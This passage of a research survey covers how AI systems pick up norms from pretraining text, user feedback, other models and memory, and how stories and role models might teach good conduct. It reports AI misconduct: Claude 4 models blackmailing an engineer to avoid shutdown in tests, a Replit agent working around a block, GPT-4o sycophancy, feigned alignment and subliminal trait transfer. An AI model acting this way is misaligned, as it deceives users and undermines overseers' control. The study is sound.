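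The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, another on the same number of misaligned ones, and the third on neither. They then gave all three fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. They left out safety training, which could have masked or magnified the documents' effect.

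The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but all scored much better than the smaller models, and the gaps between them were narrower. The gaps were narrower still on the textbook questions, which were slightly less closely related to the documents.

That order did not hold on seven chat tests, which included compliance with OpenAI's written rules, deception in cases taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and blackmail by a model that faces replacement. On five, the version trained on aligned documents and the version trained on misaligned ones scored about the same. The aligned version did better on the blackmail test, and the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. A last group of tests gave the models chances to break rules secretly or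 to cheat on impossible coding tasks, and the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

Stories about bad AI again seemed to do some good. OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation for this. They speculate that text about alignment, whether its AI characters behave well or badly, makes the subject more salient to a model, which then learns good conduct more efficiently during reinforcement learning. They also raise the less welcome possibility that such documents make a model better at noticing when it is being tested.

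Several differences could explain why one team found a large effect and the other almost none. Tice and colleagues used a small model and mixed up to 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text with ordinary text. OpenAI used a stronger model and much less synthetic text, which it added only after pretraining and didn't mix with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues' post-training consisted of conversations and preference pairs, some of them about safety, while OpenAI's relied on reinforcement learning and had no safety component. OpenAI's models also reasoned before they answered.

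The biggest difference, though, is in what the teams measured. On the questions both teams used, they found effects in the same direction, and Tice and colleagues never ran the tests on which OpenAI found no effect. OpenAI's results therefore don't contradict theirs, but they are evidence against the benefit carrying over from questions resembling the documents to realistic work. The type of post-training is the next most plausible cause of the differing results, because further reinforcement learning changed OpenAI's scores on the chat and agentic tests more than the documents did.

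### The argument that post-training matters more

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* had already argued that pretraining text is a minor influence. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI systems that escape human control, and some readers had complained that such stories could bring about what they describe. The question about designing a successor comes from that scenario.

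The group mainly argues that current models behave like the assistants their developers train them to be, and not much like the robots in films. Anthropic's model Claude seems to share the company's interest in altruism and animal welfare, although most people who write online care less about these things and most fictional robots have other interests. Even faults such as flattering users come more often from what post-training rewarded than from the pretraining text.

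The group also expects reinforcement learning to take up a growing share of training and to make models single-minded about finishing tasks, regardless of the characters in their pretraining data. Its example is an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file against instructions. When the company blocked the agent's access, it looked for workarounds and eventually tried to persuade users to make the change. The group acknowledges that it knows of no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computing power to its share of influence over a model's values.

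As direct evidence, they cite an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude on invented documents about Claude cheating at tasks. Claude then cheated more, but fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect. They add that one more story would have almost no effect, given how much other text exists. If such stories did prove harmful, AI companies could filter them out, as Turner had suggested. That would be more practical than asking everyone to stop writing about the subject.

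Tice and colleagues' results count against part of this case, since their models still differed after identical post-training. But they added billions of tokens to get that effect, so the experiment gives no reason to worry about a single essay. They also argue, though they did not test this, that the starting point could matter even if post-training eventually brings every model to the same score. A model with a poor prior might acquire a bad goal early in post-training and then feign good behaviour to protect it.

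One reader of the AI Futures Project essay accepted its practical points but found it too dismissive about unfamiliar situations. The reader suggested that where post-training offers no guidance, a model may fall back on the characters it learned in pretraining, and gave the example of chatbots that encourage people's delusions, rather like Iago. The example is a guess, and rewards for pleasing users would explain the behaviour at least as well. The general point is more serious, but OpenAI's experiment is some evidence against it. Its models had been trained on mathematics and coding but not on safety, so questions about blackmail and sabotage were unfamiliar, and the documents still made no consistent difference.

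### Compassion towards animals

The effect of training documents is easier to see when they promote a value that developers rarely train for. Partly for this reason, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 synthetic documents, mostly written in the style of institutional reports. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions and helpful AI systems already have, and none stated that the model ought to care about animals. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on questions with compassionate answers.

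Another language model graded both copies' answers to 26 new questions about animals. The copy trained on documents scored 77%, and the other copy scored 40%. The copy trained on documents had also seen about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the format may not explain its higher score.

The advantage faded when the researchers fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the first copy scored 48% and the second 42%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that was no longer significant. The gap closed partly because the second copy improved, perhaps through general practice at answering questions, but the first copy's score also fell by about 25 points.

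One side effect held up better. In another comparison, a model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for people than one trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. The difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

A separate experiment gives more direct evidence about the alignment prior. Documents that attributed compassion to AI systems raised the scores more than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI, as one would expect if a model applies what it has learned about AI characters to itself.

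Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their result conflicts with the lasting effect that Tice and colleagues found. They suggest that the order of training may be responsible, because they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Order cannot be the whole explanation, because their experiment on AI characters started from a base model and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced compassion. The amount of data may also explain the difference, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents and Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million.

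### Experiments from August and September 2026

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) comes closest to repeating the original experiment. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the ordinary documents, rather than adding stories about AI. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on what it has just read, in light of a written set of principles.

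Models trained on these comments from the start of pretraining followed the principles better than models trained on them only at the end. They also made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, and this advantage grew from about 4 points to 19 with the larger model and more data. Adding the comments late worked as well or better for resisting users who try to extract harmful answers. Tice and colleagues had found little benefit in starting early, so the best timing may depend on the type of text and the developer's goal. The gains shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the persona in the comments, and the team did not test whether the gains would survive reinforcement learning.

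Two other teams tested whether documents could limit the damage from later bad training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach models that AI systems misbehave only in a specially marked context, then trained the models on harmful advice with that marker present. The team included researchers from both the original experiment and OpenAI's. On unrelated tests without the marker, 17% of a 120-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model not trained on the documents. The result did not hold reliably for a smaller and a larger model from the same family. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking, or cheating to earn a reward, as compatible with good conduct did not protect a 70-billion-parameter model from emergent misalignment.

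*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how easily later training undoes the effect. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs. One set of training documents described clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and another described clerks who pick the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned their models on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. As with the e-mail archive, more than one rule fitted every example, and here the documents determined which one a model learned. When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on the others.

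The team reversed this by changing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew. The model with the charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though those documents contained 190 million tokens. The documents were also only partly effective for rules that the fine-tuning examples never illustrated. The largest model followed those rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them.

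Reinforcement learning weakened the effect as well. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that did write out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

Most of these results come from single runs in one invented setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones they copied. They cite work at Anthropic in which training on documents about the principles for its model improved the model's conduct in unfamiliar agentic tests, and the effects could survive reinforcement learning. In their own experiment, the model that now chose mostly by price showed no sign of the change in conversation. It recalled the charter as well as before and endorsed it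 about as often.

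## Norms picked up from users and from other models

In the pretraining experiments, researchers chose every document they added about AI, but once a system is in use, its users and other programs supply new material. Suppose seniors cut in nine times out of ten in the firm's old archive, so the e-mail model drafts an interruption every time. If staff send half of these drafts unchanged and otherwise write as before, seniors will cut in 95% of the time in the new e-mails. Retraining the model on those e-mails would teach it a stronger habit than the staff had. A curator could leave the model's own drafts out of the new training data, limit how much each round of retraining changes the model, or check its drafts before anyone sends them.

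### Tay and learning from what users type

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, the chatbot in Olson's argument about luck, on Twitter. Microsoft said at the launch that it had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it. According to Fortune (2016), Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Its new material was therefore whatever strangers chose to type, and because Tay replied in public, they could see at once which messages got the replies they wanted.

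Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes the apology that Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published on 25 March. He said the tweets did not reflect the company's values or Tay's design. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he wrote, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". A company spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users.

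Lee did not say what the attack was. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that users could tweet "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever followed. Repeating text on command is not learning a norm. But eWeek reports that Tay went from repeating such messages to producing its own, which would be harder to explain without some learning.

Removing the repeat command would have stopped Tay from parroting users. To stop it from learning bad norms from them, Microsoft would have had to control which conversations could change Tay, for instance by reviewing new ones first or limiting the influence of any one group of users. It could also have confined what Tay learned from each person to conversations with that person. Public accounts do not show how much of Tay's behaviour came from parroting and how much from learning, so the case is weaker evidence that a crowd can corrupt a machine's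 norms than its fame suggests.

### GPT-4o and learning from approval

Users can also change a model's norms by rating its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and an April 2025 update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

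One extra signal can change a norm. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' clicks score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. At equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, although each signal's scores are the same as before. The flattering answer wins whenever the clicks have more than 37.5% of the weight.

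OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The model became sycophantic, favouring users' approval over honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users click soon after reading an answer, before they find out whether the advice was good. In its second report, OpenAI added that the new signal, combined with other changes such as fresher data and better use of memory, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each of those other changes had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated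 the changes, so how much the clicks contributed is unknown.

OpenAI had tested the update before release, and most results were good. It had no specific test for sycophancy, although its written rules discouraged sycophantic behavior. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI had added to the training, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

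Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to let volunteers try some models early. The change to feedback addresses the cause most directly, but long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a click.

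Sycophancy has not gone away. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 report by Anthropic on people who ask its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A low average can therefore hide a high rate on subjects where people may badly want agreement. The figures do not show where the behaviour came from.

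### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers also use models to write training data, filter it and grade answers. In distillation, they train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that the student could pick up more than what appears in the teacher's text, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design of a subliminal learning experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. The student model starts as a copy of the same base model and never sees the instruction about owls. The researchers fine-tune it on the remaining numbers, then ask it to name its favourite animal.

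In the original study, a student trained on numbers from the teacher that favoured owls chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no preference. These figures come from Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a news-agency report on the version published in *Nature* in April 2026. When the teacher was misaligned, students trained on its numbers encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same model.

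The original study offered a partial explanation for that condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it as showing that, when both models start with the same parameters and under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction. In a simplified version, suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change δ. Its outputs on the number prompts then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and δ is proportional to |Jδ|², which cannot be negative.

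So imitating the numbers never moves the student away from the teacher's overall change, which includes its preference for owls. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small training step and doesn't prove that the student will come to prefer owls. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but in many of the experiments the teacher gets its trait from a prompt.

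Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared starting point matters, using small models with 160 million parameters. When student and teacher shared a base model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 percentage points. The preference can therefore pass to a student without a shared base model, but sharing one makes a very large difference when the student trains on text.

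It made no consistent difference when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. The text did not mention the animal, but the teacher's probabilities could still favour its name. In one version of this method, transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the training signal. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can also pass to a student when the teacher only scores the student's own text.

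Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student, fine-tuned under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf 98% of the time under that prompt but only 1% under a prompt that called it Qwen.

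Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but tuned the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is, separately for each size of LoRA add-on. With about 26,000 number sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. LoRA is therefore not the cause, but the amount of transfer depends heavily on the training method, so a dataset that looks harmless in one developer's test can pass on a trait in another's.

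The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

Feng and colleagues describe two related experiments that bear more directly on curation. In one, a teacher model with a preference, for example for Catholicism, answers ordinary requests. A filter and a judging model told what to look for remove every answer that seems to show the preference. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquire it, sometimes even when they belong to a different model family from the teacher. Later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the text that human readers and other models could often identify.

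In the other experiment, the teacher only scores existing text. Researchers take pairs of better and worse answers and measure how much the instruction "You really love owls" increases the teacher's preference for the better answer in each pair. They keep the pairs with the largest increases, and a student trained on them comes to favour owls. A model used only to filter other people's text can therefore pass on its own leanings.

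Reading the data is not enough. A curator can examine the teacher or filtering model for unwanted traits before using it, and choose one with a different base model from the student's. She can also compare the finished student with one trained on an ordinary teacher's data. This comparison should use the kinds of prompts the student will get in use, and not only direct questions. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

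### Conventions among interacting models

In subliminal learning, at least one model has the trait at the start. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studies groups of LLMs that settle on a norm nobody gave them.

The researchers used the naming game, which earlier studies had run with groups of people. In the standard version, 24 copies of one language model choose names from a list of ten letters. A program repeatedly picks two copies at random, and each chooses a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each prompt includes the copy's last five rounds but does not mention the larger group. The researchers did not train the models during the game, so a copy's behaviour could change only through this record.

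Every group came to agree on one name. Three of the four models tested did so within about 15 rounds per copy, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. But the groups settled on some names far more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference on their first move.

The researchers traced this bias in a simpler game with two names, Q and M. On its first move, one model chose them about equally often. After a match it nearly always kept the name it had chosen, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. The bias appeared on the third move. Copies that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but copies that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This gave M a small lead, which grew because it made later matches on M more likely. Testing single copies with no history would not have revealed this bias.

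The researchers then added copies that always used the other name, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. It took between 2% (one copy in a group of 48) and 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. One model abandoned the weaker name without any such copies. Comparable experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25%, so human results are a poor guide to how easily a few agents could change a group of models.

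The game provides little evidence about ethics, because no letter is better than another, the choice harms nobody, and a player has no reason except habit to resist the majority. A moral norm can be worth keeping even when everyone else has dropped it, so the experiment cannot show whether models would give up a rule against deception as easily as they give up the letter Q. Ashery and colleagues list norms about gender and race as a subject for later work. Their groups also contained copies of only one model, paired at random, whereas real systems may mix models and have fixed patterns of contact.

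The results support the researchers' advice to test groups of models as well as single ones. A developer could also clear the agents' records from time to time, or limit how many agents one outsider can control. But clearing the records would erase useful conventions too.

### Agents that keep memories

Many agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) now keep records for much longer than five rounds. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares two such designs. One stores successful ways of working in advance and reuses them, while the other keeps adding lessons from its successes and failures. Neither changes the model's parameters, so a developer who tests only the model will not see how the memory has changed the agent's behavior.

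*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that several models acted unsafely when they had a store of past experiences, but none did without it. One reason was that the agents followed simple rules that had gone along with success in the past. For example, a customer-service agent whose records show that refunds earned high ratings may start giving refunds to people who aren't owed them, much as GPT-4o learned that agreement earned approval. This can happen without an attacker like those Microsoft blamed for Tay. *SEABench* (2026), a test of agents that change with experience, uses the term "endogenous misalignment" for harm that ordinary tasks and user feedback alone can cause.

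*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how rule-breaking can also spread. An agent that has benefited from breaking a rule may break it more often, and other agents may copy the strategy until it becomes normal in the group. This is closer to an ethical problem than the naming game is, because the agents start with a rule and can gain by breaking it.

Some agents also train on their own output, which changes their parameters. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks in robots and similar systems, says that this makes models refuse unsafe requests less often. The curator then has to watch both the new training data and the agent's memory.

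An agent's memory can go wrong even if every experience in it was harmless, because agents often summarise old records to save space. "This client likes quick replies" might become "this client wants quick replies" and then "never keep this client waiting", which is enough to make the e-mail model start interrupting juniors again. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring this drift by turning the current memory and a trusted reference record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating the distance between them. A large distance is a warning, but a small one is only weak evidence that the memory is sound, because "wait for the junior" and "don't wait for the junior" may be close together by this measure. Somebody also has to keep the reference record accurate.

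Another approach is to check each lesson before the agent stores it. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes Anchor, a system that returns to the decision a proposed lesson came from and tests how the lesson changes the agent's behaviour there. Tay's conversations never got a comparable review. The check could catch a lesson that was wrong in the original case, such as giving a refund to someone who wasn't owed one. It would be less likely to catch a lesson that suited that case but not the next, such as answering at once for a junior who had gone home ill.

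## Role models: imitation and stories about good conduct

Aristotle thought that many ethical lessons suit one case but not the next. He doubted that a young person could have good judgement, which he called *phronesis* or practical wisdom. It concerns particular situations, and people get to know those only through experience. He therefore recommended listening to experienced people even when they cannot prove what they say. On this view, people become honest or brave largely by watching honest and brave people handle many cases, and then practising.

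### Working out what a good person values

Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, similarly proposed a machine that would learn from other people's reactions, from reviewing its own past choices and from observing role models. For learning from role models, they suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a person's behaviour rather than a reward and estimates the reward that the person seems to be pursuing. The machine then trains on the estimated reward in the usual way.

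Suppose the firm borrows the e-mail of an admired manager at another company, who usually lets her juniors answer. In each thread she can wait for the junior to answer or cut in, and waiting delays the client's answer by h hours. A designer first guesses what the manager might care about and writes it as a reward with unknown weights. The reward for waiting is w − ch, where w is the value of letting the junior finish and c is the penalty for each hour of delay. The reward for cutting in is 0.

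The designer also has to assume how closely her choices follow the reward, since nobody is perfectly consistent. A common assumption is that she chooses action a with probability

P(a) = e^R(a) / Σ e^R(b)

where R(a) is the reward for that action and the sum covers every action b open to her. With two actions, this becomes P(wait) = 1/(1 + e^−(w − ch)), which is the formula that preference training uses for raters. In a task with many steps, R(a) becomes the total reward she can expect if she starts with a.

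Her record then determines the weights. If she waits in 90% of the threads where waiting causes a one-hour delay, and in 50% of those where it causes a four-hour delay, the best fit has w − c = ln 9, or about 2.2, and w − 4c = 0. This makes c about 0.73 and w about 2.93, so she values letting a junior finish as much as avoiding four hours of delay.

When the firm trains its e-mail model on this reward, the model should wait if the delay is two hours and interrupt if it is six, although her record contains neither case. If the delay is one hour, it should wait every time, while she waited nine times out of ten. The method treats her occasional interruptions as lapses, so the model can end up more consistent than she was. But if she interrupted those juniors because they were about to send out a confidential file, the model fails to learn some of her best judgement.

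Berberich and Diepold like the method because nobody has to write a moral reward by hand. Hand-written rewards can miss their purpose, as the points in CoastRunners did. They argue that imitating virtuous people could solve the problem of matching a machine's values to human ones. That seems too strong, because the designer in the example chose two features before looking at any data. So if the manager mainly wanted to spare her juniors embarrassment, the method would still describe her as someone who likes people to finish.

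### Starting from a goal

Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, gives role models a smaller part. He starts from eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing, and treats virtues as the traits that help an agent achieve it. For a machine, he replaces flourishing with a measurable goal, such as receiving more praise and less blame, and a running score of how well the agent is doing.

In his design, one neural network classifies the situation and passes it to the network for the relevant virtue, such as courage. That network chooses an action, and the agent carries it out. Another network then classifies the result, perhaps as praise. The learning system strengthens the tendency that produced the action if the score has gone up and weakens it if the score has gone down. In the simplest version, a virtue is a single adjustable number between two vices, such as cowardice at −1 and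 recklessness at +1.

An agent of this kind takes another as a role model if they share a goal and the other has a higher score. It can then copy the role model's virtue settings or, if it cannot see them, imitate the role model's behaviour. A high score may be due to luck, so Stenseke suggests also requiring a score that luck is unlikely to explain. He admits that these conditions suit artificial agents better than people, who rarely have goals that can be stated formally.

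A year later he built a version, described in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022). Simulated agents live on an island with no food and cross bridges to find some. They may fall into the water and call for help, beg for food, or ask where food is growing. Rescuers risk drowning, givers risk starving, and anyone can lie about where the food is. Each agent has settings for courage, generosity and honesty. In the general model behind the simulation, an agent seeks the behaviour that maximises the expected value of Σ γ^t Φ, where Φ is the reward from its goal at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

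Stenseke reports that the agents learned to tackle these cooperation problems. They learned from rewards, without a role model, so the simulation supports his account of learned virtues but does not test whether watching good agents helps.

### Choosing the role models

Somebody still has to choose the admired manager, and judging her a good example already requires a moral standard. Gabriel raised this worry about moral experts, and Stenseke adds that people may disagree strongly about who is virtuous.

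One reply, from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, is that people recognise role models by admiring them and need no prior definition of virtue. Stenseke describes an attempt by Govindarajulu and colleagues to formalise this, in which one agent admires another whose actions repeatedly please it. Stenseke objects that the agent is really judging by results, because whether an action pleases it depends on the consequences. Human admiration is also unreliable, since people have admired many ruthless generals.

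Berberich and Diepold would let each culture choose its own role models, preferably by democratic vote. This has an advantage over voting on principles, because people can agree that someone is good while disagreeing about why. But the winners would reflect the voters' prejudices, much as Delphi's verdicts reflected those of its annotators. Stenseke's conditions require no vote because they take the goal as given. In his design the developers choose the goal, and he acknowledges that their choice may be hard to justify.

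According to Stenseke, Bauer raises a related objection that an imitator can be only as good as its role model and may miss rules that nearly everyone accepts. Stenseke doubts the first part because a student may have better judgement or more willpower than the teacher. The steadier e-mail model is a small example. The second part is harder to answer, since a manager who is exemplary with juniors may never have faced a question about bribery, for example.

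### Finding enough good conduct to learn from

Even if everyone agreed on the role models, few detailed records of them would exist. Berberich and Diepold consider the lives written by Plutarch, stories of saints, the Bible and reports about Muhammad, which people have long used for moral education. They concede that there is probably too little of this material for a machine to imitate reliably, and that the situations it describes differ too much from modern ones.

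Berberich and Diepold propose a "modern 'Plutarch'", a large collection of recordings in which ordinary people deal with set situations. They expect the participants to behave better than usual because they know they are being recorded. That is probably right, but if everyone in the recordings knows they have an audience, the data fits "behave well" and "behave well when someone is watching" equally.

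Serious dilemmas pose a further problem because they are rare, and staging them could hurt people. Berberich and Diepold think realistic simulations may be the best option, but recognise that people may act differently when nothing is at stake.

### Conduct without its reasons

The manager may let juniors answer because she is kind, because her company requires it or because she dislikes writing e-mail. Her e-mail threads could look the same in each case, and the difference would appear only if the company dropped its rule. Inverse reinforcement learning goes further than copying her behavior because it estimates the trade-offs she is willing to make, but it doesn't explain why she makes them.

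Berberich and Diepold call the ability to give reasons the most pressing challenge for their approach, and they do not claim to have solved it. A machine that follows a principle can cite it, but one with learned virtues could only describe how experience formed them. If a neural network holds those virtues, they are also hard to read from its weights. Stenseke argues that imitation captures only behaviour, while a goal can represent the values behind it. However, his agents also use neural networks, and he accepts that their workings may be just as opaque.

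Teachers face a similar difficulty. In *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education?*, Han distinguishes imitation, which means copying what someone did, from emulation, in which a student works out how the role model decides and develops a strategy that also works in other situations. Han recommends pairing examples with reflection and discussion so that students do more than copy.

Han defends the use of role models partly by citing evidence that AI systems trained on examples outperform systems built from rules. But in that research an "example" is any item of training data, including the firm's ten years of interruptions. The evidence therefore favours learning from cases over rules, whether or not the people in those cases behave well.

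### Rewards from story plots

A storyteller can invent situations that are missing from records of real behavior and can explain why a character acted. Researchers tried to use stories for moral training before language models could follow long ones. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) introduced Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison's system Quixote. It built on Riedl's earlier program Scheherazade, which used story plots from many people to build a "plot graph" of which events normally happen and in what order. Quixote turned this graph into rewards, and an agent learned by trial and error to act as the protagonist would.

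In a plot for the e-mail model, the client might ask a question, and the junior might make a promise, check the figures and reply. The model would earn a reward for each step that follows the plot and a penalty for interrupting before she replies. Popular Science's *How Can We Teach Morals To Robots?* quotes Riedl as saying that AI has to adopt the values of a particular society, which stories already contain.

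In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) report that the Quixote system was effective in Robbery World, a simulated bank robbery, when tested with stories by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. But a plot graph represents the order of events and leaves out most of what a narrator says about motives. It also makes the protagonist's conduct the standard, even though the protagonist of a robbery story may well be the robber.

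### Claude under another name

Language models can learn from the narration itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used fiction to change its models' behaviour. The company had found that Claude 4 models acting as agents in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this kind of harmful action agentic misalignment.

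Kutasov and colleagues blame those models' safety data, nearly all of which came from ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that a model given tools and a dramatic set of e-mails treats the prompt as the start of a story and falls back on its alignment prior.

To test this, the researchers changed the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The result fits the idea that post-training improves one persona and that a different name partly detaches the model from it. It does not show where the other characters' conduct came from, and science fiction is only one possibility. Companies often give a model their own brand name, so they would be wise to test it under that name too.

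Claude's constitution describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. After training on documents about it, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. A model can therefore describe the character it is meant to imitate without fully answering as that character.

### Fiction about well-behaved AI

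The researchers then had a language model write stories, clearly presented as fiction, in which an AI acts in line with the constitution. They did not aim the stories at the situations they would test, which were blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on a general set of conversations, and compared it with a model trained only on the conversations. Training on the stories significantly reduced misconduct in the tests. The models' pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have learned the expected answer from it.

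This result is more encouraging for fiction than the one Tice and colleagues got with their rewritten novels. One possible reason is that Anthropic's stories were about an AI's own conduct, while the AI companions in the novels had few decisions to make.

It also counts somewhat against Han's worry that a few good role models may achieve little in a society with bad norms, a situation he compares to training a language model on prejudiced text. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 400,000 times as many tokens as Anthropic's stories contained. A small amount of fiction can evidently change a model's behaviour if the model trains on it after pretraining, at least until further training.

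In another experiment, the team used about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, that showed a character's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions. The characters set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Many stories were about ordinary exchanges with users. The team reasoned that models learn about characters largely from human psychology, so a character with good "mental health" might also behave well in situations that weren't in the stories.

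Adding these stories to the documents about Claude and its constitution reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with using the documents alone. This is the best evidence that stories help beyond plain description, although some of the gain could come from the extra text.

Training on a large set of constitution documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, which is still nearly one test in five. The drop reflects both together. The researchers expect more text to lower the rate further. In separate experiments, they reached much lower rates with other methods, including training on conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas.

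Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which feature of the stories matters. They believe the psychological content helps, but any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work equally well. A researcher could test this by training three models: one on the stories as written, one on the same plots without the characters' thoughts, and one on versions with a human in place of the AI. If the third model improved as much as the first, the benefit would come from the stories' examples of good conduct in general, not from their portrayal of AI.

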